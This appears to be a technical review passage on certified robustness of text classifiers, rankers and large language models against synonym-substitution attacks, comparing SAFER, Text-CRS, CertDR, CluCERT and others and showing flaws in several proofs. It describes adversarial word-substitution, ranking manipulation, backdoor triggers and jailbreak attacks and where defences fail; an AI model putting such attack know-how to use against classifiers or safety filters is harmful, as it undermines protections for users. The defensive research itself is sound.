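Wang and colleagues measured how long WordDP and SAFER took to certify a text. WordDP averaged 6.25 seconds for an IMDB review and 3.21 seconds for an AG News item. SAFER averaged 230.35 and 96.68 seconds, or 37 and 30 times as long. At 230.35 seconds per review, certifying the 1,250 reviews in the SAFER experiment would take 80 hours.

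Wang and colleagues attribute SAFER's slowness to the time it spends comparing the synonym sets of different words. But the overlaps between these sets don't depend on the text, so a defender can compute them once and store them. Looking them up then takes negligible time compared with running a neural network thousands of times.

Both methods spend most of their remaining time running the base classifier on random copies. If Wang and colleagues used the same number of copies for both, storing the overlaps should cut SAFER's measured time on IMDB by roughly 97%, to about the same as WordDP's. If they gave SAFER more copies, part of the gap would remain, but because of that choice rather than a difference between the methods. If each copy takes the same time, SAFER's standard 5,000 copies would explain the whole gap only if WordDP used about 136.

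### Text-CRS and its rerun of SAFER

Zhang and colleagues reran SAFER to compare it with Text-CRS, which draws close synonyms more often. They tested 500 texts from each collection and drew 100,000 copies per text to estimate the vote. These are the certified accuracies for synonym substitution, in percent, with lists of 50, 100 and 250 words:

| Collection and network | SAFER, 50 | SAFER, 100 | SAFER, 250 | Text-CRS, 50 | Text-CRS, 100 | Text-CRS, 250 |
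|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, recurrent | 86.4 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 87.0 |
| AG News, BERT | 92.0 | 89.2 | 87.2 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| Amazon, recurrent | 82.8 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 83.6 |
| Amazon, BERT | 90.2 | 86.4 | 86.2 | 93.6 | 90.2 | 87.6 |
| IMDB, recurrent | 77.8 | 77.6 | 77.0 | 84.0 | 81.6 | 78.8 |
| IMDB, BERT | 86.4 | 82.8 | 75.8 | 89.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |

Text-CRS is ahead of SAFER in 17 of the 18 pairs. The exception is Amazon with the recurrent network and 50-word lists, where SAFER leads by 0.2 points, although Zhang and colleagues write that Text-CRS was more accurate in all settings. Many of Text-CRS's leads are small for a sample of 500, where 0.8 points is four texts. Zhang and colleagues also tested CISS, a method that combines interval bounds with smoothing. On IMDB with BERT and 250-word lists, CISS reached 84.0%, 5.2 points more than Text-CRS.

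A higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean more protection. The Text-CRS procedure certifies a text whenever the top label's share is provably above one half, however small the certified radius. With two labels and 50-word lists, a share below 0.548 gives a radius of less than one step, which doesn't cover even one swap for the closest synonym. The table appears to count such texts as certified. The Text-CRS figures also depend on a proof that can fail when synonym rankings disagree.

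Training and voting with Text-CRS caused only small losses in clean accuracy. On AG News with BERT, accuracy fell from 93.68% to between 92.63% and 93.24%, depending on the size of the lists. The largest loss was 5.1 points, on IMDB with the recurrent network and 250-word lists.

SAFER's results in the rerun differ from those Ye and colleagues originally reported. With BERT on IMDB and lists of 100 words, Zhang and colleagues certified 82.8% of texts, compared with the original 87.35%, even though they drew more copies, which should have helped. The gap is more than two standard errors, so the lists or the training probably differed. SAFER also did best with the shortest lists in all six rows, whereas Ye and colleagues had found K = 100 better than K = 50. The Amazon results, 80–90% in the rerun and 24.92% in the original, are not comparable because Zhang and colleagues used two labels instead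 of five.

### Certifying texts that already fooled another classifier

Zhang and colleagues also gathered texts from five attacks that had fooled the undefended networks. They then ran the defences on 500 of these texts for each combination of attack, collection and network. On the TextFooler texts, the average certified accuracy was 88.0% with Text-CRS and 86.5% with SAFER.

The introduction to the Text-CRS paper reports a much larger advantage, with an average certified accuracy of 81.7% and a 64% improvement over earlier methods. This average covers all five attacks, four of which reorder, insert or delete words. SAFER can't certify against those four, so Zhang and colleagues count its certified accuracy on them as zero, which reduces its average to 17.3%. On synonym substitution, the one attack that both methods can certify against, Text-CRS leads by 1.5 points.

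SAFER still labelled many of these other texts correctly, although it had no guarantee for them. Its average accuracy was 80.0% on reordered texts, 71.8% and 75.7% on texts from two insertion attacks, and 66.8% on texts with deleted words. However, the attackers had built these texts to fool a different classifier and had no chance to adapt them to SAFER. Random substitution often breaks such precisely tuned changes.

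### Attacks aimed at SAFER itself

Zeng and colleagues gave the attacker that chance by letting each attack query SAFER while it searched for changes. They used BERT on AG News, tested 1,000 items and drew 100 copies for each prediction. SAFER had the same synonym table as TextFooler. The accuracies under attack, in percent, were:

| Attack | What it changes | BERT without a defence | SAFER, averaged scores | SAFER, votes |
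|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words, using the shared table | 5.6 | 26.1 | 78.6 |
| BERT-Attack | Words, using BERT's suggestions | 16.3 | 29.0 | 63.4 |
| DeepWordBug | Letters | 16.6 | 31.9 | 78.4 |

SAFER's nearly unanimous votes are a better explanation for the 78.6% than the shared table, because they give a greedy attack little information to guide its changes. The table can't be the main reason, since SAFER did equally well against DeepWordBug, whose misspellings are not in any synonym table. Zeng and colleagues measured the entropy of the predictions, which is zero for a unanimous vote and grows as the votes spread out. It averaged 0.006 for SAFER, compared with 0.587 for their own method, RanMASK, with 90% of the words hidden.

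Accuracy under attack can be misleading when a classifier votes. RanMASK's accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 68.6% with 5% of the words hidden and only 51.9% with 90% hidden. Yet the first version can certify almost no changes, while the second can certify more than half of the items against five changed words. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend averaging scores instead of voting when comparing defences in experiments, though they expect voting to protect deployed systems better.

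The 26.1% shows how much the attack achieves when it can see small changes in the scores. It doesn't show that any certificate failed, since SAFER certifies only the vote.

### Attacks with a list the defender has not seen

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared defences that had no access to the attacker's synonyms. They limited attackers to 50 substitutes per word and required each altered text to stay close to the original by an automatic measure. An attacker could change at most 30% of the words in an AG News item and 10% in an IMDB review. On AG News with BERT, the results in percent were:

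| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 |
| Training on attacked texts | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 |

SAFER helped against all three attacks, but training on attacked texts helped more. That defence provides no certificate and needs only one run of the network per text. Li and colleagues found RanMASK the strongest of the certified defences under these conditions.

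On IMDB, SAFER's accuracy was 91.5% on clean text, but 39.5% under TextFooler, 40.0% under TextBugger and 38.5% under BERT-Attack. These attacks could change about 21 of the 208 words in an average review. Ye and colleagues had certified 87.35% of reviews against an attacker who could change every word, but only to listed synonyms.

It's harder to tell how much of the drop comes from SAFER not knowing the attacker's synonym list. Li and colleagues' 31.8% on AG News under TextFooler is close to the 26.1% that Zeng and colleagues measured with averaged scores and a shared list, and far from the 78.6% they measured with votes. If Li and colleagues also averaged the scores, withholding the list may have made little difference on AG News. A clean test would change only whether SAFER knows the attacker's list, and keep the voting rule, training and attack the same.

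### Which figures can be compared?

SAFER's results with BERT on AG News range from 26.1% to 93.2%, depending on what the researchers measured:

| Experiment | What the figure measures | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Certified accuracy on unaltered texts | 87.2–92.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Certified accuracy on texts that had fooled an undefended BERT | 93.2 |
| Zeng and colleagues, votes | Accuracy while TextFooler attacks SAFER, shared list | 78.6 |
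| Li and colleagues | Accuracy while TextFooler attacks SAFER, unseen list | 31.8 |
| Zeng and colleagues, averaged scores | Accuracy while TextFooler attacks SAFER, shared list | 26.1 |

Apart from sampling error, accuracy under attack should never be lower than certified accuracy for the same classifier and synonym list. The 78.6% accuracy under attack is lower than the 87.2–92.0% certified accuracy, so the two experiments must have used different lists or differently trained classifiers. TextFooler's table has up to 50 synonyms per word, which may be many more than the list in the Text-CRS experiments has. Zeng and colleagues don't report SAFER's certified accuracy with TextFooler's table, so their results don't show how much a long list lowers it.

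The 93.2% is higher than the accuracy on unaltered texts, probably because an attack starts from texts that the undefended classifier labels correctly, which leaves out the hardest ones.

The fairest comparisons are within a single experiment. The SAFER paper compares smoothing with interval bounds on convolutional networks, and the tables of Zeng and colleagues and of Li and colleagues compare defences under the same attack. Comparing SAFER with Text-CRS is harder, even within one table, because their certificates assume different limits on the attacker. WordDP's 97.2% and SAFER's 87.35% on IMDB are barely comparable, since the first is conditional accuracy under a WordNet attack and the second is certified accuracy for a synonym list built from word vectors.

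Some later tables also repeat old measurements. *MaskPure* (2024), which presents a defence that hides words and fills them in again, lists SAFER at 95.2% clean accuracy and 78.4% accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack on AG News. It takes both figures from Zeng and colleagues and describes the comparison as not entirely fair. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports new tests of SAFER and AdvFooler, a defence that adds noise inside the network. AdvFooler did better than SAFER on AG News with BERT, while SAFER was among the best defences on IMDB. AdvFooler also needed much less computation to train and run.

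### Reruns since 2025

Newer experiments test these methods on other problems, and none appears to repeat SAFER's original measurement. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tests SAFER and Text-CRS against backdoors, which an attacker plants in a model so that a trigger in the text produces a chosen label. Neither method's certificate covers this threat. On SST2, three backdoor attacks succeeded 87–92% of the time without a defence, 54–61% with SAFER and 49–56% with Text-CRS. SAFER also lowered clean accuracy from 91.7% to 83.0–84.5%. This loss is much larger than on AG News, probably because the sentiment of a single sentence can depend on one word.

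*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) tests Text-CRS on detectors of machine-written text. A2T, a word-substitution attack, succeeded 45.47% of the time without a defence and 14.31% of the time with Text-CRS. Its success rate was 6.24% with CERT-ED, which deletes random tokens, and 5.09% with the best defence, which used adversarial training.

For ordinary text classification, *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) compares seven defences for BERT on SST2, but not SAFER. The TextFooler attack cut accuracy to 6.59% without a defence and to 41.63% with the best one, so synonym attacks remain effective against trained defences.

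The latest certified results come from methods that don't vote. Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% certified accuracy on the Yahoo collection by limiting how fast a network's output changes and how sharply that rate varies. Their proofs cover recurrent and convolutional networks, and each word's synonym set contains its nearest neighbours within a fixed distance. This result isn't directly comparable with SAFER's 81.16% because the collection and synonym sets differ.

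## Does the method carry over to ranking models and large language models?

SAFER's proof carries over to search ranking once an average score replaces the vote. It would also hold for a large language model that assigns labels, because the theorem applies to a base classifier of any size or design. But *CluCERT*, the main method that smooths large language models with synonyms, adds steps that its proof doesn't cover, and its certificates can be false.

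### Ranking documents

A search engine usually works in two stages. A fast search picks perhaps 100 candidate documents, and a ranking model then scores each one's relevance to the query and sorts them. Authors who want more visitors have a reason to manipulate that score. PRADA, an attack on ranking models, does so by replacing important words in a document with synonyms.

In *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) certify the top of a ranked list, since few readers look further down. The top k places are certified if no document below them can enter them, whichever listed synonyms its author uses.

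Their method, CertDR, scores random copies of each document and ranks the documents by average score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so SAFER's count of shared copies still works. At worst, every copy lost in an attack scored 0 and every new one scores 1, so the average can rise by at most q_X, where X is now the document. The list gets a certificate if

score at place k − score at place k + 1 − largest q_X among the documents below place k > 0.

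SAFER subtracts q_X twice because an attack can lower one label's share while raising another's. In ranking, an author can raise their own document's score but can't lower the score of the document at place k. The guarantee therefore holds even if all the lower-ranked documents are attacked at once. It doesn't cover changes to the query, and the order within the top k places can still change.

The test is stricter than it needs to be because it combines the best score below place k with the largest q_X, even when they belong to different documents. Suppose k is 10 and the document in tenth place scores 0.80. The eleventh scores 0.60 with a q_X of 0.10, and the fortieth scores 0.20 with a q_X of 0.50. The test computes 0.80 − 0.60 − 0.50, which is negative, so it doesn't certify the list. But neither of the lower two can score above 0.70 after an attack, so checking documents one at a time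 would certify the list if no other document below tenth place could exceed 0.70.

Wu and colleagues tested 200 queries on each of two collections from MS MARCO, a set of real web searches. One contains whole documents with an average of 1,129 words, and the other contains passages averaging 58 words. They compared BERT with Duet, an earlier neural ranker, and BM25, a standard formula based on matching words. The attacker could change every word. The percentages of queries certified were:

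| Ranker and collection | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, documents | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Duet, documents | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| BERT, documents | 15.5 | 13.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| BM25, passages | 12.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Duet, passages | 7.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| BERT, passages | 14.0 | 15.0 | 9.5 | 3.0 |

These figures are far below SAFER's for film reviews, partly because of sampling error. With 1,000 copies per document and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.086, so two neighbouring documents must differ by more than that even if no synonym affects their scores. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, at most 11 of the 99 gaps in a list of 100 documents can be that wide. The margin is also too small, because it allows for errors in only two scores, but the method picks those two documents by comparing all the estimates. Covering all 100 scores would require a margin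 of about 0.13.

CertDR also makes the ranking worse. Wu and colleagues scored rankings of whole documents by dividing 1 by the position of the first relevant document in the top ten, then averaging over queries. An ordinary BERT ranker scored 0.443. The smoothed version scored 0.226 with ordinary training. Training on randomly altered documents raised that to 0.364, recovering nearly two-thirds of the loss.

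PRADA raised the rank of 96.7% of the attacked documents when the ranker had no defence, 57.0% when it had trained on altered documents, and 40.0% with CertDR. The CertDR figure counts only certified queries. Wu and colleagues certified 3.0% of 200 queries for whole documents at k = 10, so the figure is based on six queries. It is consistent with the certificates because they cover only entry into the top ten, and a document can climb from place 60 to place 30 without entering it.

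### A rival that hides words

In *RobustMask*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that CertDR's defender has to know the attacker's synonyms. Their ranking method hides random words instead, and they report certifying the top ten for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR.

The published proof does not support that figure. If a document has ten words and each copy shows five of them, there are 252 ways to choose the five, and half of them include any given word. Suppose the ranker scores a copy 1 if it shows a certain word that is absent from the original document, and 0 otherwise. An attacker who replaces any word with that one raises the average score from 0 to 0.5. The bound in *RobustMask* correctly multiplies the probability that a changed word is visible, 0.5, by the average score of the copies that show it, 1. But it then multiplies the result by 1/252, the probability of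 a single choice of words, which is already included in the 0.5. The bound therefore allows a rise of only 0.002.

For a 58-word passage with 17 words hidden, the extra factor makes the bound about 2 × 10^14 times too small. Almost any list would then pass the published test for any number of changed words. Since Liu and colleagues report 58% rather than nearly 100%, their experiments may have used a different formula.

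### CluCERT

Large language models are harder to smooth than BERT because each run costs more and many are available only through a paid interface, so the defender can't retrain them on altered text. *CluCERT*, published in March 2026, instead tries to make the copies easier to label. It has four steps:

1. A language model rates the importance of each word, and the method keeps a fixed number of the most important ones.
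2. The method picks random positions in the trimmed text and replaces those words with similar ones, drawn from WordNet, from words with nearby vectors, and from specialist word lists. It makes 1,000 copies in this way.
3. A clustering program groups the copies by meaning, and the method discards all but the largest group.
4. The language model labels the remaining copies, and the most common label wins.

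In the paper's example, trimming a sentence about an airline leaves "The response delayed flights was thoughtful and showed genuine concern passengers". One copy replaces "response" with "reaction" and "concern" with "care".

Let L be the number of words after trimming, s the number of positions that keep their word in each copy, and R the number of words the attacker may change. The claimed bound is that an attack changes each label's vote share by at most γ × Δ, where

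Δ = 1 − C(L − R, s) / C(L, s).

Δ is the probability that the s words a copy keeps include at least one of the attacker's R words. γ lies between 0 and 1 and is meant to measure how often the label changes in those copies. As in SAFER, a text gets a certificate if the winning label's lead, after allowing for sampling error, exceeds 2γΔ. The certified radius is the largest R that meets this condition.

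The experiments used GPT-3.5 as the classifier and compared *CluCERT* with RanMASK and with SelfDenoise, a 2024 method in which a language model fills in hidden words. GSM8K is a collection of school-level mathematics problems. The average certified radii, in words, were:

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| *CluCERT* without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
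| *CluCERT* | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

*CluCERT* was also about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, mainly because looking up a synonym is quicker than generating a replacement with a language model. In separate tests with Vicuna, TextBugger attacks succeeded on 29.8% of AG News items with CluCERT, compared with 34.4% with SelfDenoise and 47.1% with RanMASK.

The GSM8K result should raise doubts about the certificates. The theorem is stated for every replacement of up to R words, not only synonyms. If an attacker changes "3 boxes of 12 pencils" to "5 boxes of 12 pencils", the correct total changes from 36 to 60. If a certificate for one changed word were true, the smoothed model would give the same answer to both problems and get at least one wrong. The average radius of 1.16 means that many problems received such certificates, so either those certificates are false or the model's answers don't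 depend on the numbers.

### A synonym gives away the hidden word

The proof comes from work on masking, where each copy of the text has some positions blanked out. If the blanks cover every word the attacker changed, the copies of the original and the attacked text are identical and get the same label. Only copies with at least one changed word visible can get a different label, and their share is Δ.

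*CluCERT* replaces each hidden word with a synonym, so a copy still depends on the word it hides. The appendix assumes that choosing the positions fully determines the replacement. This assumption isn't enough, because the replacement must also be the same for both texts, whatever words they had in those positions.

The paper's example of an attack shows how this can fail. Replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" in the airline sentence changed a language model's label from positive to mixed. Suppose the substitutes for "thoughtful" are "considerate" and "caring", and those for "polite" are "courteous" and "civil". Suppose also that the model labels a copy positive if it contains "thoughtful" or one of its substitutes, and mixed if it contains "polite" or one of its substitutes. The model then labels every copy of the original sentence positive and every copy of the attacked sentence mixed.

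The trimmed sentence has 11 words. If each copy keeps four of them, Δ for one changed word is 4/11, or 0.36. A unanimous vote has a lead of 1, which exceeds 2 × 0.36 even with γ at its maximum of 1. The original therefore gets a certificate against any single-word change, even though this change reverses the whole vote.

SelfDenoise avoids this problem if its language model sees only the masked text when it fills the gaps. *CluCERT* gets much of its speed by replacing that step with a synonym lookup, and the lookup invalidates the proof.

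### The factor γ is an estimate

Even with real blanks, the published value of γ could produce false certificates. The appendix defines γ as the highest probability, over all allowed attacks and choices of positions, that the label changes when a copy keeps a changed word. But the proof assumes that a text and a choice of positions fully determine the copy. If the classifier also gives each copy a fixed label, this probability is either 0 or 1 for each attack and choice. A single case in which the label changes therefore makes γ equal to 1, and the factor gives no reduction.

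The method instead sets γ to about the winning label's vote share, and Zeng and colleagues make a similar substitution in RanMASK. This choice relies on the fact that an attack can take away only copies that had the winning label and kept one of the attacked words. It also relies on the assumption that copies with those words are no more likely to have the winning label than other copies, but an attacker will choose the words that the label depends on most.

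For example, a ten-word review has two possible labels, and each copy shows two of its words and leaves the rest blank. There are 45 possible copies, and nine of them show "thoughtful". If the classifier labels all nine positive, along with 22 of the other 36, the positive share is 31/45, or 68.9%. Δ for one change is 0.2, so with γ = 0.689 the bound subtracts 13.8 points. That leaves 55.1%, and the review gets a certificate. But if the attacker replaces "thoughtful" with a word that makes all nine copies negative, the positive share falls to 22/45, or 48.9%, and the label changes. With γ = 1, the bound would have subtracted 20 points, and the review would correctly have received no certificate.

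### Trimming and filtering

The certificate counts changes in the trimmed text, but the attacker edits the full text before the language model trims it. Suppose the attacker changes "airline's" to "carrier's", and the model now keeps that word and drops "passengers". The trimmed text becomes "The carrier's response delayed flights was thoughtful and showed genuine concern". The theorem compares texts position by position, and this one differs from the earlier version in ten of its 11 positions. One synonym in the input therefore produced far more changes than any of the average radii would cover.

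Keeping only the largest cluster also hides how close the vote was. Suppose 510 of the 1,000 copies fall into a cluster that the model labels positive, and 490 into one that it labels negative. Without filtering, positive leads by only two percentage points, too little for a certificate. After filtering, the vote is 510 to 0 for positive. If an attack moves 20 copies from the first cluster to the second, the filtered vote becomes 510 to 0 for negative.

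The bound limits how much the vote shares among all copies can change. Here those shares changed by only two points, while the filtered shares changed by 100 points. In its theorem on clustering, *CluCERT* assumes that filtering raises the winning label's share, then applies the bound to the filtered shares without proving that it holds for them. *CluCERT* also concludes that the radius always grows, but the increase in its proof is rounded down to a whole number and can be zero.

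Filtering also invalidates the Clopper–Pearson interval used to account for sampling error. The interval requires independent draws, but whether filtering keeps a copy depends on how the other copies cluster.

### What would make it sound?

A defender could fix these problems without giving up synonyms:

- **Replacement:** Use SAFER's overlaps to account for what a substitute reveals. The guarantee would then cover a stated synonym list instead of every possible word.
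- **The factor γ:** Set it to 1 when using the masking bound. SAFER's test doesn't need it.
- **Trimming:** Make the random copies from the full text and trim each copy afterwards. Trimming then becomes part of the base classifier, which the proof allows to be anything.
- **Filtering:** Judge each copy on its own, without comparing it with the input or the other copies. Count a rejected copy as a vote for an extra label, "discard", and calculate all shares from the full set of copies. An attack then changes each real label's share by at most q_X, so SAFER's test still works with the two leading real labels.

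A method that keeps some words unchanged to preserve meaning loses SAFER's ability to certify long texts against many changes. Suppose each word stays as it is with probability 0.4 and is otherwise drawn uniformly from a group of ten synonyms that includes it. The distributions for two words in the group then have an overlap of only 0.6, the same as with masking. Two changes reduce the product of the overlaps to 0.36, which is too low for any certificate. Redrawing every word, as SAFER does, would keep the overlap at 1.

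The simplest sound method is to use SAFER with a large language model as the base classifier. The model may give the same text different labels from one run to the next, but CertDR's version of the proof covers this, because the probability that the model gives a substituted copy a certain label is a number between 0 and 1, like a ranking score. The practical obstacles are that each text needs thousands of runs and that the model is difficult to train on substituted text.

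### Other ways to smooth language models

A chatbot's free-form answer has no label to vote on. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues deal with this by sorting answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, or the commands a robot can carry out. Chen and colleagues describe three things a defender could certify: a detector's verdict on the user's request, the absence of "sure" at the start of the chatbot's answer (an opening that many attacks try to force), or a separate judge's verdict on the finished answer. They test only the first and expect the last to be difficult in practice.

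Chen and colleagues' method for calculating the worst case could also help with synonyms. It sorts the possible copies by how much more likely an attack makes them, then finds the classifier that would lose the most votes while matching the observed vote share. This gives the best bound obtainable from that share for any known random distribution, including one that favours close synonyms. They work out the formulas only for masking and for draws from the whole vocabulary, where every attack of the same size has the same effect. With synonym lists, attacks of the same size can have different effects, so a defender would also have to find the worst synonyms for each text.

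Chen and colleagues' experiments give another reason to want a proof. A strong attack reduced most of the non-random defences they tested to almost 0% robustness, but left random ones at 62–88%. They expected true robustness to be low because the attack could add enough text to change what a request means. They therefore conclude that the randomness hampered the attack's search, and don't take the higher figures as evidence of safety.

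Other recent methods certify different kinds of attack, and none of them draws synonyms:

- *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) calls its method "semantic smoothing", but it hides tokens. It always keeps the tokens that give a prompt its structure and shows the model a random selection of the others.
- *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) analyses SmoothLLM, which changes random characters in a prompt. Its guarantee assumes that changing at least a certain number of characters in the attacker's text almost always makes the attack fail. An attacker who finds a sturdier text is outside the guarantee.
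- *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* inserts, deletes, replaces and swaps pieces of text, concentrating on passages that a search marks as likely to contain a backdoor trigger. It also adds noise to the model's weights.

Delattre and colleagues smooth text and images together, and show that separate certificates for the two can't simply be combined. Suppose a safety filter gives the correct label to 75% of random copies, and changing either the text or the image leaves 80% of the copies unchanged. Either change alone can lower the correct label's share to 55%, which is still above one half. Making both changes leaves only 64% of the copies unchanged, so the label's share can fall to 39%. Their experiments used a threshold much lower than one half. The joint certificate covered an average of 0.33 arbitrary token changes, compared with 1.02 for text alone.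 For tokens added at the end, the joint certificate covered an average of 3.07, compared with 3.26 for text alone.

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) describes the recent method most similar to synonym smoothing. The method selects a random subset of tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their vectors. Its certificate depends on both the number of tokens changed and how far their vectors move, so replacing a word with a near neighbour counts as a smaller attack than replacing it with an unrelated word. SAFER makes a similar distinction with its synonym list, but doesn't need access to the model's vectors.
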